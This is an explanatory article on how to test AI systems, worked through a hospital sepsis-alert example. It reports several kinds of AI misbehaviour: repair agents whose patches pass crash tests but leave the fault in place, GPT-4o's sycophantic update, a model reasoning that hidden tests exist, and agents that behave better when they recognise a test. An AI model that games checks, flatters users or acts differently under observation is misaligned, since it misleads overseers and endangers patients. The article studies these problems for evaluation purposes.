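The diversity of two images is found by drawing their feature lists as arrows from the same point and squaring the area of the parallelogram that has those arrows as sides. If the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the arrows are at right angles and the diversity is 1. If they are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the images are nearly the same and the diversity is 0.01. The correlation between diversity and faults was still low, at around 0.3, but testers can calculate diversity without access to the model, which matters to a hospital whose supplier keeps the model secret. The experiments used only images, so it is unknown whether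 the measure would work for patient records.

### A newer criterion and its critics

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that comparing a neuron to a line of code was a mistake from the start. A line that doesn't run has no effect, while a neuron below the threshold can still influence the network's answer. Neurons in the same layer also work together. Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), therefore measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary, and how far they vary together. For a layer with m neurons:

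layer score = sum of |covariance| over all pairs of neurons / m²

Each neuron also pairs with itself, which adds its own variance to the sum. The total score is the sum of the layer scores. Yuan and colleagues report that NLC tracks both the diversity of a test set and its ability to reveal errors.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) raise the basic objection that the score can fall when testers add tests. If a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the four tests exercise everything that the first two did.

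To keep the NLC score from falling as tests are added, Yuan and colleagues update it only when it rises, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the +10 and −10 tests run first, the score reaches 100 and stays there. If the +5 and −5 tests run first, it goes from 25 to 62.5 and stops. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that a network's last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so the other layers have little effect on the score. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing.

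Kim and colleagues also dispute some of the supporting evidence. The 2021 comparison assumed that slightly altered images which the network still classified correctly made a weaker test set than the originals. They checked this on 101 deliberately damaged networks. The altered images detected 46 of them and the originals detected 44. The difference is too small to show that the altered set was better, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that it was worse.

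Kim and colleagues conclude that a coverage measure should never fall as tests are added, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. These conditions are sensible for tracking progress, but a measure can meet them without being a good predictor of faults. The original neuron coverage meets all three and has little or no demonstrated relation to faults. A supplier who reports neuron coverage to the hospital therefore gives it almost no evidence about how many patients the tool will miss.

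### Covering situations

Counting situations brings coverage closer to what matters on the ward, but the list quickly becomes too long. Suppose the hospital describes each patient by ten conditions, such as age group, ward and kidney function, and each condition has five possible values. The number of combinations is:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

At 50,000 patients a year, the hospital would need at least 195 years to see every combination once, even with no repeats. Some combinations are impossible, but removing them would rarely shorten the list enough.

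Pairwise testing is a common compromise. Testers choose cases so that every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of every other condition. With three yes/no conditions, four patients are enough instead of eight:

| Test patient | Fever-suppressing drug | Dialysis | Transferred from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |
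| D | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. But no test patient has all three conditions, so a tool that fails only for patients with all three will pass every test, even with 100% pairwise coverage.

The savings grow with the number of conditions, and so does the number of untested combinations. Ten conditions with five values each form 45 pairs of conditions, which give 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values. Fewer than 50 well-chosen patients can cover all 1,125. The same conditions form 120 sets of three, which give 120 × 125 = 15,000 combinations of three values. Each patient covers 120 of these, so 50 patients can cover at most 6,000, or 40%. The tests will therefore usually miss a failure that needs three particular values.

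Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that neural networks violate the assumption, made by testers of ordinary software, that inputs exercising the same part of the program will either all fail or all succeed. If the tool misses 10% of sepsis patients who are both on dialysis and on the fever-suppressing drug, one such test patient has only a 10% chance of revealing the problem. The hospital would need 29 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Full pairwise coverage requires only one test per pair, which is far too few to measure how well the model performs.

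Situation coverage also gives every situation the same weight. Suppose 10 of the hospital's 200 situations account for 90% of its patients. Testing only those 10 would give 5% coverage, while testing only the other 190 would give 95% coverage but leave out 90% of patients. The hospital could weight each situation by its number of patients, but that would give little weight to rare situations, which may be the most dangerous. Neither version counts unlisted situations, so the missing mass, the chance that the next patient is of a kind never seen in the sample, needs a separate estimate.

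### What coverage reliably shows

Low coverage is easier to interpret than high coverage, because tests can't reveal faults in code they never execute. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program, but advise against using it as a quality target. A target also encourages weak tests, because the quickest way to raise the percentage is to write easy ones that execute many lines and check very little.

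The names of the untested items are therefore more useful than the percentage. If the hospital has tested 30 of its 40 listed failure modes, it can't work out what to do next from the 75% figure. The other ten might include an alert that arrives during the shift change and an order that no nurse has confirmed. The hospital can write a test for the unconfirmed order that afternoon, or block the tool from sending orders until that test exists.

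Coverage gaps are useful for finding missing tests when they are in lines, situations or failure modes, because people can read these and work out what test to add. Neuron coverage works poorly for this, because knowing that neuron 4,071 never exceeded its threshold doesn't help a nurse or a programmer decide which kind of patient to add.

Coverage can also show that tests have fallen behind the system. If the supplier adds a feature and line coverage drops from 90% to 70%, much of the new code probably has no tests. If coverage stays at 90%, the hospital still needs to know whether the tests would detect a fault in the new code. The supplier can check this by inserting a few faults and running the tests.

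## How a passing test suite can hide faults

A test can execute a faulty line of code and still pass. *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (Hossain and Dwyer, 2022) lists four conditions for a test to detect a fault: the test must execute the faulty code, the code must cause an error inside the program, the error must reach the output, and something must check the output and judge it wrong.

For example, a test will reveal the unit-conversion mistake in the hospital's temperature feed only if a test patient's reading goes through the conversion, the wrong value changes whether the tool gives an alert, and the test checks that result against the correct one.

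These conditions also depend on the assumptions that the test ran, that somebody thought to test the property that went wrong, and that the system behaves the same way in tests as on the ward. Any of these assumptions can be false, and checking them often takes only minutes.

### Checks that never ran

Software teams often use a release gate, a program that runs a set of checks and blocks the release if one fails. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a gate for software that looks for problems in sensor readings. The gate finished in 48 seconds and reported a pass, but it had not run either of the two checks meant to confirm that the software stays silent when nothing is wrong. It had also run only six of its eight checks for inconsistent results.

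One of the databases was not ready when the checks started, so every check that used it ended in an error. The gate recorded these checks as unavailable and left them out of its calculation. For false alarms, its rule was:

pass if violations among completed checks = 0

No checks completed, so the gate recorded no violations and passed. The consistency part combined its completed results into one answer and failed the release only if that answer was "false". If none of its checks had run, the answer would have been "none", so this part wouldn't have failed the release either.

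The gate kept passing for about two weeks because a setup step had turned the database error into a warning. It ran quickly because it was skipping the work, but the short running time looked like a good sign.

The repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a failure does. The gate now also works out from the definitions of the checks how many it should run:

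pass only if completed checks = expected checks and violations = 0

The next run failed on the same six of eight, and the gate passed again only when every check ran. But that pass doesn't show how well the software did on the checks. One detector in the same system was responding with a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. The repaired gate would still have passed if that detector had stopped responding.

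Jeon collected nine mistakes of this kind but didn't count the systems without one, so the paper can't show how common they are. A team can still check its own gate by running it once with every check prevented from completing, for instance by disconnecting the test database. If the hospital's release test for the sepsis tool then reports a pass, the gate is broken. Knowing about the problem is not enough to avoid it, since Jeon found the same mistake in a program written to keep identifying details out of the paper's own files.

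A gate can also record the wrong result for a check that did run. SWE-bench is a collection of real software problems for testing AI coding agents. A program reads the test logs to decide whether each agent's patch (its change to the code) passed. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), correcting this program changed the recorded results of 79 patches in one version of the collection. Running such a program on the log of a test known to have failed is a quick way to find this kind of error.

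### Wrong answers that pass

SWE-bench takes its problems from open-source projects. An agent reads a bug report and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes tests from the project's developers. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests may not catch faults in a different fix.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had screened for fairness. They had a language model write tests for code that the existing tests missed. Then they had it write plausible but wrong patches and add tests to catch them, which is mutation testing with more realistic faults. The stronger tests rejected about one in five patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). In one problem, a program had to convert a database password to text before using it. The original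 test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

The one-in-five figure depends on what counts as wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* also describes an audit of 877 passing patches from three systems. Running all the developers' tests, instead of only the selected ones, showed that 68 (8%) were wrong. Comparing each patch's behaviour with that of the official fix flagged 260. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. If the 77 were typical, between 8% and 28% of the 877 patches were both flagged and wrong.

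METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into open-source projects, to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that their projects had in fact merged. Half overestimates the share of patches that were faulty, because some rejections concerned style. The agents had no chance to revise their work, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

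Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. One test required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Human reviewers found that the main problem in about 9% of the tasks was that incomplete fixes could pass.

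A team can test an oracle by giving it answers it should reject. For example, the hospital could take 40 correct summaries of its sepsis procedure, change the dose in 20, and count how many of those pass. If ten pass, the oracle misses roughly half of such errors. The 20 unaltered summaries show how often it rejects correct work.

### Language models as judges

Summaries and advice rarely have a single right answer, so developers often use another language model as the oracle. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, asked three models to judge patches from 35 coding agents without running the code, and compared the verdicts with the test results. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, let Claude models run code, but gave them a harder sample in which every wrong patch had already passed SWE-bench's original tests. The study also varied the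 effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Study | Judge | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li (medians across agents) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 10% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 67% | 6% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 47% | 6% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% |

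Two smaller Claude models accepted between 49% and 78% of the wrong patches. These figures may be too high, because the tests used to label patches wrong can be too strict. Of the 55 wrong patches that Shen and colleagues used, 32 failed a test of behaviour that the bug report may not have required. Li had a separate model examine 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted, and it rated 23% of them correct. Allowing for such mislabelling lowered GPT-5 mini's average acceptance of wrong patches only from 61% to 57%.

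A judge this weak still helps a little. If one patch in six is wrong, 83% are right before any review. Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepts 94% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones:

share of accepted patches that are right = (0.833 × 0.943) / (0.833 × 0.943 + 0.167 × 0.473) ≈ 91%

Judges can also reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test on hardware designs in which 11 of 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) similarly found that models often reject correct programs when they judge them without running tests. A judge's results on one kind of task are therefore a poor guide to its results on another.

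A judge can agree with human experts most of the time and still be useless. If 90% of the hospital's summaries are right, a judge that accepts every summary agrees with the experts 90% of the time but catches none of the errors. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that, on one common benchmark, kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than simple agreement.

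If the hospital knows a judge's error rates, it can correct the judge's score, an approach that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops. With a as the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and b as the share of right answers it accepts:

true share right = (share accepted − a) / (b − a)

Suppose 90% of the summaries are right, a is 66% and b is 87%. The judge accepts 84.9% of all summaries, and the formula recovers the true figure:

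(0.849 − 0.66) / (0.87 − 0.66) = 0.90

Now suppose the supplier updates the model that writes the summaries. The new version produces just as many faulty summaries, but their errors are more convincing, so the judge accepts 76% of the faulty summaries and 85.9% of all summaries. With the judge's old error rates, the formula estimates that 95% of summaries are correct, when the true share is still 90%.

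In Li's data, the judges accepted wrong patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than wrong patches from the other half. When Li corrected a new version's score using the previous version's error rates, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

Adding judges may not help much, because they tend to be wrong about the same cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries of three language models did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge.

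It is more useful to have people grade a fresh sample of outputs after each update. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about faulty student programs and found that the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With a small set of human grades, the researchers could still estimate the share of valid feedback to within 1.2%. At the hospital, a doctor could grade 50 current summaries. If only about five are wrong, that is too few to measure how often the judge accepts wrong summaries, so the hospital would also need the summaries with altered doses. Altered doses may be easier to spot than real mistakes, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

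### Tests that share the system's blind spots

When one model writes both a program and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model that had read faulty code wrote a test that passed only while the bug was there. People can make the same mistake if they work out the expected results by reading the program. To find such errors, the hospital can ask a nurse who hasn't seen the code or its output to work out the answers to ten cases from the written rule, then compare them with the expected results in the tests.

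Test cases can also leak into the training data. Suppose the supplier tested the sepsis tool on 1,000 patients with sepsis, but 200 of them were also in the training data. If the tool flagged all 200 and 75% of the other 800, its overall detection rate would be:

(200 + 600) / 1,000 = 80%

On new patients the rate would be 75%, so the hospital should expect 500 missed cases a year instead of 400. The supplier can search for patients who appear in both sets and recalculate the rate without them.

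The search is harder with a language model, because its training data may include much of the public internet. OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Verified and found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. Shen and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the bug reports and asked it to write the official fixes. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that didn't appear in the reports, and all of those lines for 38 of 67 problems. A hospital can run the same kind of recall test on its own questions, or write a few new questions after the model's release and check whether the model scores lower on them.

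Opus 5.5 accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its review drew heavily on memory of the official fix, compared with 46% otherwise. The patches in those reviews may have been harder to judge, and Opus itself decided which reviews relied on memory. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that having seen the official fix makes a reviewer less likely to accept wrong patches.

A developer who can see which tests fail may do only enough to make them pass. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) studied agents that repair crashes in the kernel, the central program of an operating system. Some patches made the kernel leave a function before the point where it had crashed. Others replaced a bad value with a valid one to prevent the crash. Both kinds pass a test that checks only for the crash, although the original fault remains.

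Something similar could happen at the hospital. Suppose the sepsis tool gives no alert for 12 patients with missing temperatures, and the supplier adds a rule that gives one whenever the temperature is missing. All 12 tests now pass, but the tool also gives an alert for every healthy patient whose temperature nobody has taken yet. The hospital can guard against this by reporting only six of the failures and retesting on the other six, together with some patients who have no temperature reading and no sepsis. The retest needs the patients without sepsis because the supplier's rule would also pass the six unreported cases.

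### A property that nobody tested

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

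OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

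A larger user trial would probably not have revealed the fault, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. More users would only have made the favourable result look more certain.

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems, but the release process included none of this work. In an inventory, sycophancy would be a row with no test beside it. A team can find such rows in an hour by asking of each one which test would fail if the problem occurred.

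A passing test suite won't reveal a property missing from the inventory, but a list of broad risks may help. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) sorts the risks of language models into six categories: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. Sycophancy doesn't fit neatly into any of them, so a team could have tests in all six and still not measure it.

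The expert testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had. The company now says it will block a release on such grounds even when the measurements look good. It doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it's unclear how many good updates this policy would block. A less drastic response is to ask the testers for examples and turn them into a measurement before deciding. If a nurse in the hospital's trial says the alerts feel late, someone can compare the times of the last 20 alerts with when nurses first became worried about those patients.

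### Tests that a model can recognise

A system may also behave better in a test than in normal use. On one of the SWE-bench problems that OpenAI reviewed, the company's GPT-5.2 model wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model couldn't see the tests, but it had worked out that there would be some. It also remembered that a later version of the software had a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not explicitly mention.

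One remark doesn't show how often models recognise tests, or whether GPT-5.2 would have acted differently if it hadn't suspected one. Counting such remarks across many tests would give only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Even so, an agent that recognises tests could badly distort their results. Suppose that in 1 of 50 cases on the ward, the hospital's agent sends an order that no nurse has confirmed. Suppose also that it recognises 90% of test cases and never sends an unconfirmed order in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 500. A test of 500 cases has a 37% chance of showing no unconfirmed orders, whereas 500 cases on the ward would include about ten.

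The hospital can look for this by running the same cases twice, once as obvious tests and once in disguise. The obvious tests might have patients called "Test" who were all born on 1 January, while the disguised versions would have ordinary names and dates and the usual clutter of a real record. If the agent sends no unconfirmed orders in 300 obvious tests but six in the 300 disguised ones, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time. Equal results would be less conclusive, because the agent may have recognized the disguised cases as tests from a clue that nobody removed. Replaying real requests from the ward, without carrying out the agent's orders, leaves fewer such clues.

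## Estimating the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept it

A test of the sepsis tool can show how often it misses a patient. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the hospital also needs to know how often a miss leads to harm and how severe that harm is. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss for one case:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × expected severity

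Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, uses this formula as the starting point of a procedure for approving AI systems. In the hospital, the tool misses 400 of 2,000 sepsis patients a year, so P(failure) is 0.20. Suppose nurses, without an alert, catch 60% of the missed patients in time for prompt treatment. The other 160 get treatment late. If late treatment adds three days in hospital on average, the loss for the year is:

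2,000 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 3 = 480 extra days

If nurses come to rely on the tool and catch only 40% of the missed patients in time, 240 get late treatment and the loss rises to 720 days. Testing the model again would not reveal the increase, because each factor needs its own kind of evidence:

| Factor | Evidence | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| P(failure) | Tests on patients like the hospital's own | Testing mostly easy or mostly difficult cases |
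| P(harm given failure) | Simulated shifts in which the tool gives no alert for a sick patient | Assuming that nurses will notice because a procedure tells them to check |
| Expected severity | Outcomes of similar patients who got prompt and late treatment | Blaming the delay for harm that sepsis would have caused anyway |

Severity has to be a quantity that people can meaningfully add, such as days or money. Srivastava advises against turning harms such as lost trust into numbers and averaging them, which would repeat the mistake of the risk priority number. The hospital can instead estimate the probability that such a harm reaches a stated level.

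The loss also needs a baseline. Suppose 300 sepsis patients a year got late treatment before the hospital had the tool. If everyone the tool flags gets prompt treatment, the tool prevents 140 late treatments a year when nurses catch 60% of the cases it misses, but only 60 when they catch 40%. If they caught fewer than 25%, more patients would get late treatment than before, even though the tool would still flag 80% of cases.

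The formula covers only harm that follows a failure. Srivastava makes separate estimates for misuse and for harm from a system that works as specified. For example, false alarms at the expected rate might keep nurses busy and so delay treatment for 30 patients a year. Some of the 30 may also be among the 160 patients whom both the tool and the nurses missed, so the total lies between 160 and 190. If nobody knows the overlap, 190 is the cautious estimate.

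### Controls that fail together

The hospital would underestimate late treatments if it multiplied the tool's miss rate by the staff's earlier rate of late treatment, because the patients the tool misses also tend to be hard for staff to recognise. The tool misses 20% of sepsis patients, and staff treated 15% late before the hospital had the tool. Multiplying these rates assumes that the two failures are independent, and gives 3%, or 60 patients a year, far below the 160 in the example.

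Without evidence of independence, Srivastava recommends using only the limits that hold for any relationship between two controls. If they fail with probabilities a and b:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

Two controls that fail 10% and 20% of the time could fail together between 0% and 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, they would fail together 2% of the time. For the hospital, the range is 0% to 15%, or 0 to 300 patients.

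Even the upper limit of 300 holds only if staff still perform as well as they did before the tool arrived. If relying on the tool reduced the share of missed patients they catch to 20%, there would be 320 late treatments. The hospital therefore has to measure the nurses' performance while they use the tool.

A direct way to measure a control's effect is to cause the same failure with the control on and off. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without the control and 1 of 80 with it. The control seems to prevent about 96% of the harm, but the samples are small. Comparing the highest plausible harm rate with the control to the lowest plausible rate without it gives a reduction of only 59%. The decision should use the lower figure, provided the control was the only difference between the two sets of tests.

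### What an average hides

Suppose two tools each lead to an average of 160 late treatments a year. With one tool, the number is close to 160 every year. With the other it is usually 110, but in one year out of 20 a faulty update goes unnoticed for months and the number reaches 1,110:

(0.95 × 110) + (0.05 × 1,110) = 160

A hospital that tried both tools for three years would have an 86% chance of seeing only good years from the second, and would probably prefer it. But the second tool's expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of years, is about 1,110, compared with about 160 for the first.

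This measure requires a credible estimate of how often the bad years occur, and hospitals rarely have one. Srivastava's alternative is a stress scenario, which describes a severe but plausible event and states its assumptions without assigning a probability. The hospital might ask what would happen if an update silenced the tool on every ward during a flu outbreak, with a fifth of the nurses off sick. Srivastava requires at least one such scenario for every severe or irreversible harm, even if the expected loss is low.

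### Testing in proportion to real use

A measured failure rate predicts next year's failures only if the test cases occur in the same proportions as in real use. Engineers call a description of those proportions an operational profile. The hospital's might look like this:

| Where the patient is | Share of sepsis patients | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 60% | 15% |
| General wards | 30% | 25% |
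| Intensive care | 10% | 35% |

Weighting each place's miss rate by its share of patients gives an overall rate of 20%, or 400 misses a year. Testing equal numbers of patients from the three places would give an estimate of 25%, or 500 misses. The hospital can still test extra intensive-care patients if it reweights the results to match each place's share of patients, as in importance sampling.

### Conservative Bayesian bounds

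By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 3,000 trials with no failures to show with 95% confidence that a failure affects no more than 1 patient in 1,000. That calculation leaves out everything else the hospital knows about the tool. Bayesian methods combine test results with prior belief, but they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can honestly supply those probabilities.

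Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Suppose engineers have reviewed how the software attaches alerts to records, and are 80% sure that it chooses the wrong record for at most 1 patient in 10,000. The method takes this one statement and assumes the least favourable beliefs compatible with it. All of the 80% goes to a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst that the statement allows. The other 20% goes to a rate just above the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000, because a tool that only slightly exceeds the limit is the most likely to pass the test undetected. After n clean trials, the confidence that the tool meets the limit is at least:

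confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the prior confidence (0.8), ε is the rate it refers to (0.0001) and p is the limit (0.001). After 3,000 clean trials, the result is 98%. The number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 1,730 |
| 50% | about 3,270 |
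| 10% | about 5,700 |

A good design review can therefore reduce the amount of testing needed, while a team with serious doubts needs more testing than the rule of three requires. The weak point is where the 80% comes from, because a team that wants to finish early can choose a convenient figure. The team should therefore record its prior confidence, and the reasons for it, before the test begins.

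The formula works only if no trial fails. After a failure, the least favourable reading becomes that the engineers' 80% confidence was entirely in a rate of exactly zero. The failure disproves that rate, so their statement no longer supports any confidence. They would also need to state how low they believe the rate could realistically be.

### Kinds of patient nobody has seen

All of these estimates assume that the sample represents future patients, including unusual ones. The Good–Turing estimate measures how far a sample falls short. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it to study facts that appear only once in a model's training data. The estimate of the missing mass, the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind, is:

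missing mass ≈ kinds seen exactly once / cases in the sample

Suppose the hospital sorts 1,000 patients by ward, age group and main illness, and 12 of the resulting kinds appear only once. The estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, so about 600 of next year's 50,000 patients would belong to kinds absent from the sample.

This works because each patient in the sample can be treated as the next arrival after the other 999. That patient's kind is new only if none of the other 999 share it, which is true for 12 of the 1,000 patients. So 1.2% of these imagined arrivals are of a new kind.

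The estimate is rough because so few kinds appeared exactly once. If another four kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.3% to 2.1%, or 160 to 1,040 patients a year. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites a guarantee that holds however common the different kinds are, but for 1,000 cases it allows an error of more than six percentage points, which is too large to be useful here.

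The tool may still handle an unseen kind of patient well. If sepsis is as common among the 600 as among other patients, 24 of them will have it. Even if the tool missed all 24, it would miss about 19 more than at its usual rate. The missing mass would be much more worrying for an agent that can change any patient's record.

Good–Turing estimates how often unseen failure modes will turn up, whereas capture–recapture estimates how many there are. A thousand unseen failure modes could together affect only one patient a year.

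### Good–Turing in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the same reasoning to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on many automatically generated inputs. Ecologists sample animals and record their species. *STADS* treats each input as a sampled animal, and defines its species as the path it takes through the software, together with whether it causes a crash.

In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once:

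447 / 63,600,000 ≈ 7 in a million

No input had caused a crash, so any crash would have been a new species, and the chance that the next input would cause one was at most about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer's display would have misled a tester because it showed only the time since the last new path. That time fell from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second, although new paths had become about nine times rarer.

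Böhme also estimated the total number of paths, but less reliably. At 24 hours, the fuzzer had found an estimated 97.9% of the paths it could reach, which implies a total of about 5,200. By the end of the week it had found 5,392, so the paths found in the first day were at most 94% of the total.

The estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can produce, in the proportions it produces them, so a rate of 7 in a million random inputs can't be read as a rate per photograph that a user opens. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that certification companies could set limits on residual risk estimated this way and issue certificates that state the conditions. One condition might be that the attacker's fuzzer and resources are no better than the assessor's. An attacker with a better fuzzer could find weaknesses much sooner.

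### Blind-spot mass

One previous example of a kind of patient is better than none, but it isn't enough to show that a model works for that kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore count every kind with fewer than a chosen number of examples, τ:

blind-spot mass = total probability of all kinds with fewer than τ examples

When τ is 1, this is the missing mass. Higher values also include kinds that are present but rare. Suppose 30% of the hospital's sepsis patients belong to kinds with fewer than five examples in the supplier's data. The tool catches 85% of the other patients and 68% of these:

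(0.70 × 0.85) + (0.30 × 0.68) ≈ 80%

The overall rate of 80% does not show the weaker one. Pal and colleagues describe this relationship as poor coverage putting a ceiling on accuracy. But poor coverage limits accuracy only if the model does badly on rare kinds, and a model that generalises well may not do badly on them.

They tested the measure on data from motion sensors that people wore during activities such as walking and climbing stairs. In a public data set, defining a kind by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the data were the same. For τ = 5, it was about 95% in a second data set with a still finer definition, and also in a set of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

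Pal and colleagues take this match as evidence of a general property of AI systems in use. A simpler explanation is that both data sets were small relative to the number of kinds they contained. Among 275 admissions, a diagnosis has to account for nearly 2% of patients to appear five times, and few diagnoses are that common. The exact match also depends on how finely Pal and colleagues chose to divide the sensor data.

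Their calculation also leaves out unseen kinds. Instead of the Good–Turing estimate, they used each kind's share of the sample as its probability, so every unseen kind got a probability of zero. For τ = 1, the result would be zero for any data set. Their 95% is therefore only the share of the sample that belongs to rare kinds.

The hospital faces the same choice of definition when it sorts its 1,000 patients:

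| What defines a kind | Kinds seen once | Estimated share of unseen kinds | Patients a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Ward, age group and main illness | 12 | 1.2% | 600 |
| Ten conditions with five values each | 940 | 94% | 47,000 |

All three estimates can be correct answers to different questions. The coarsest definition groups patients on the fever-suppressing drug with everyone else on their ward, which hides a difference that matters. The finest treats nearly every patient as a separate kind. A useful definition groups patients for whom the tool is likely to behave in the same way. The hospital should base the definition on known causes of failure and settle it before counting. Otherwise, a supplier could get almost any percentage by redefining the kinds.

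### Replaying real conversations

The largest published attempt to test in proportion to real use is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate after release.

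They compared forecasts with real use for several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test because they were fixed before the team looked at the outcomes. However, the team had updated the method after the model's release. The main comparison was with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

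When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The existing tests were right in 7 of 13 (54%), which is close to chance. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the existing tests' poor result is plausible because their difficult prompts are not representative of what users ask.

The simulation looks weaker when compared with the simpler prediction that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall. It was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed most, but a developer can't know before release which kinds those will be.

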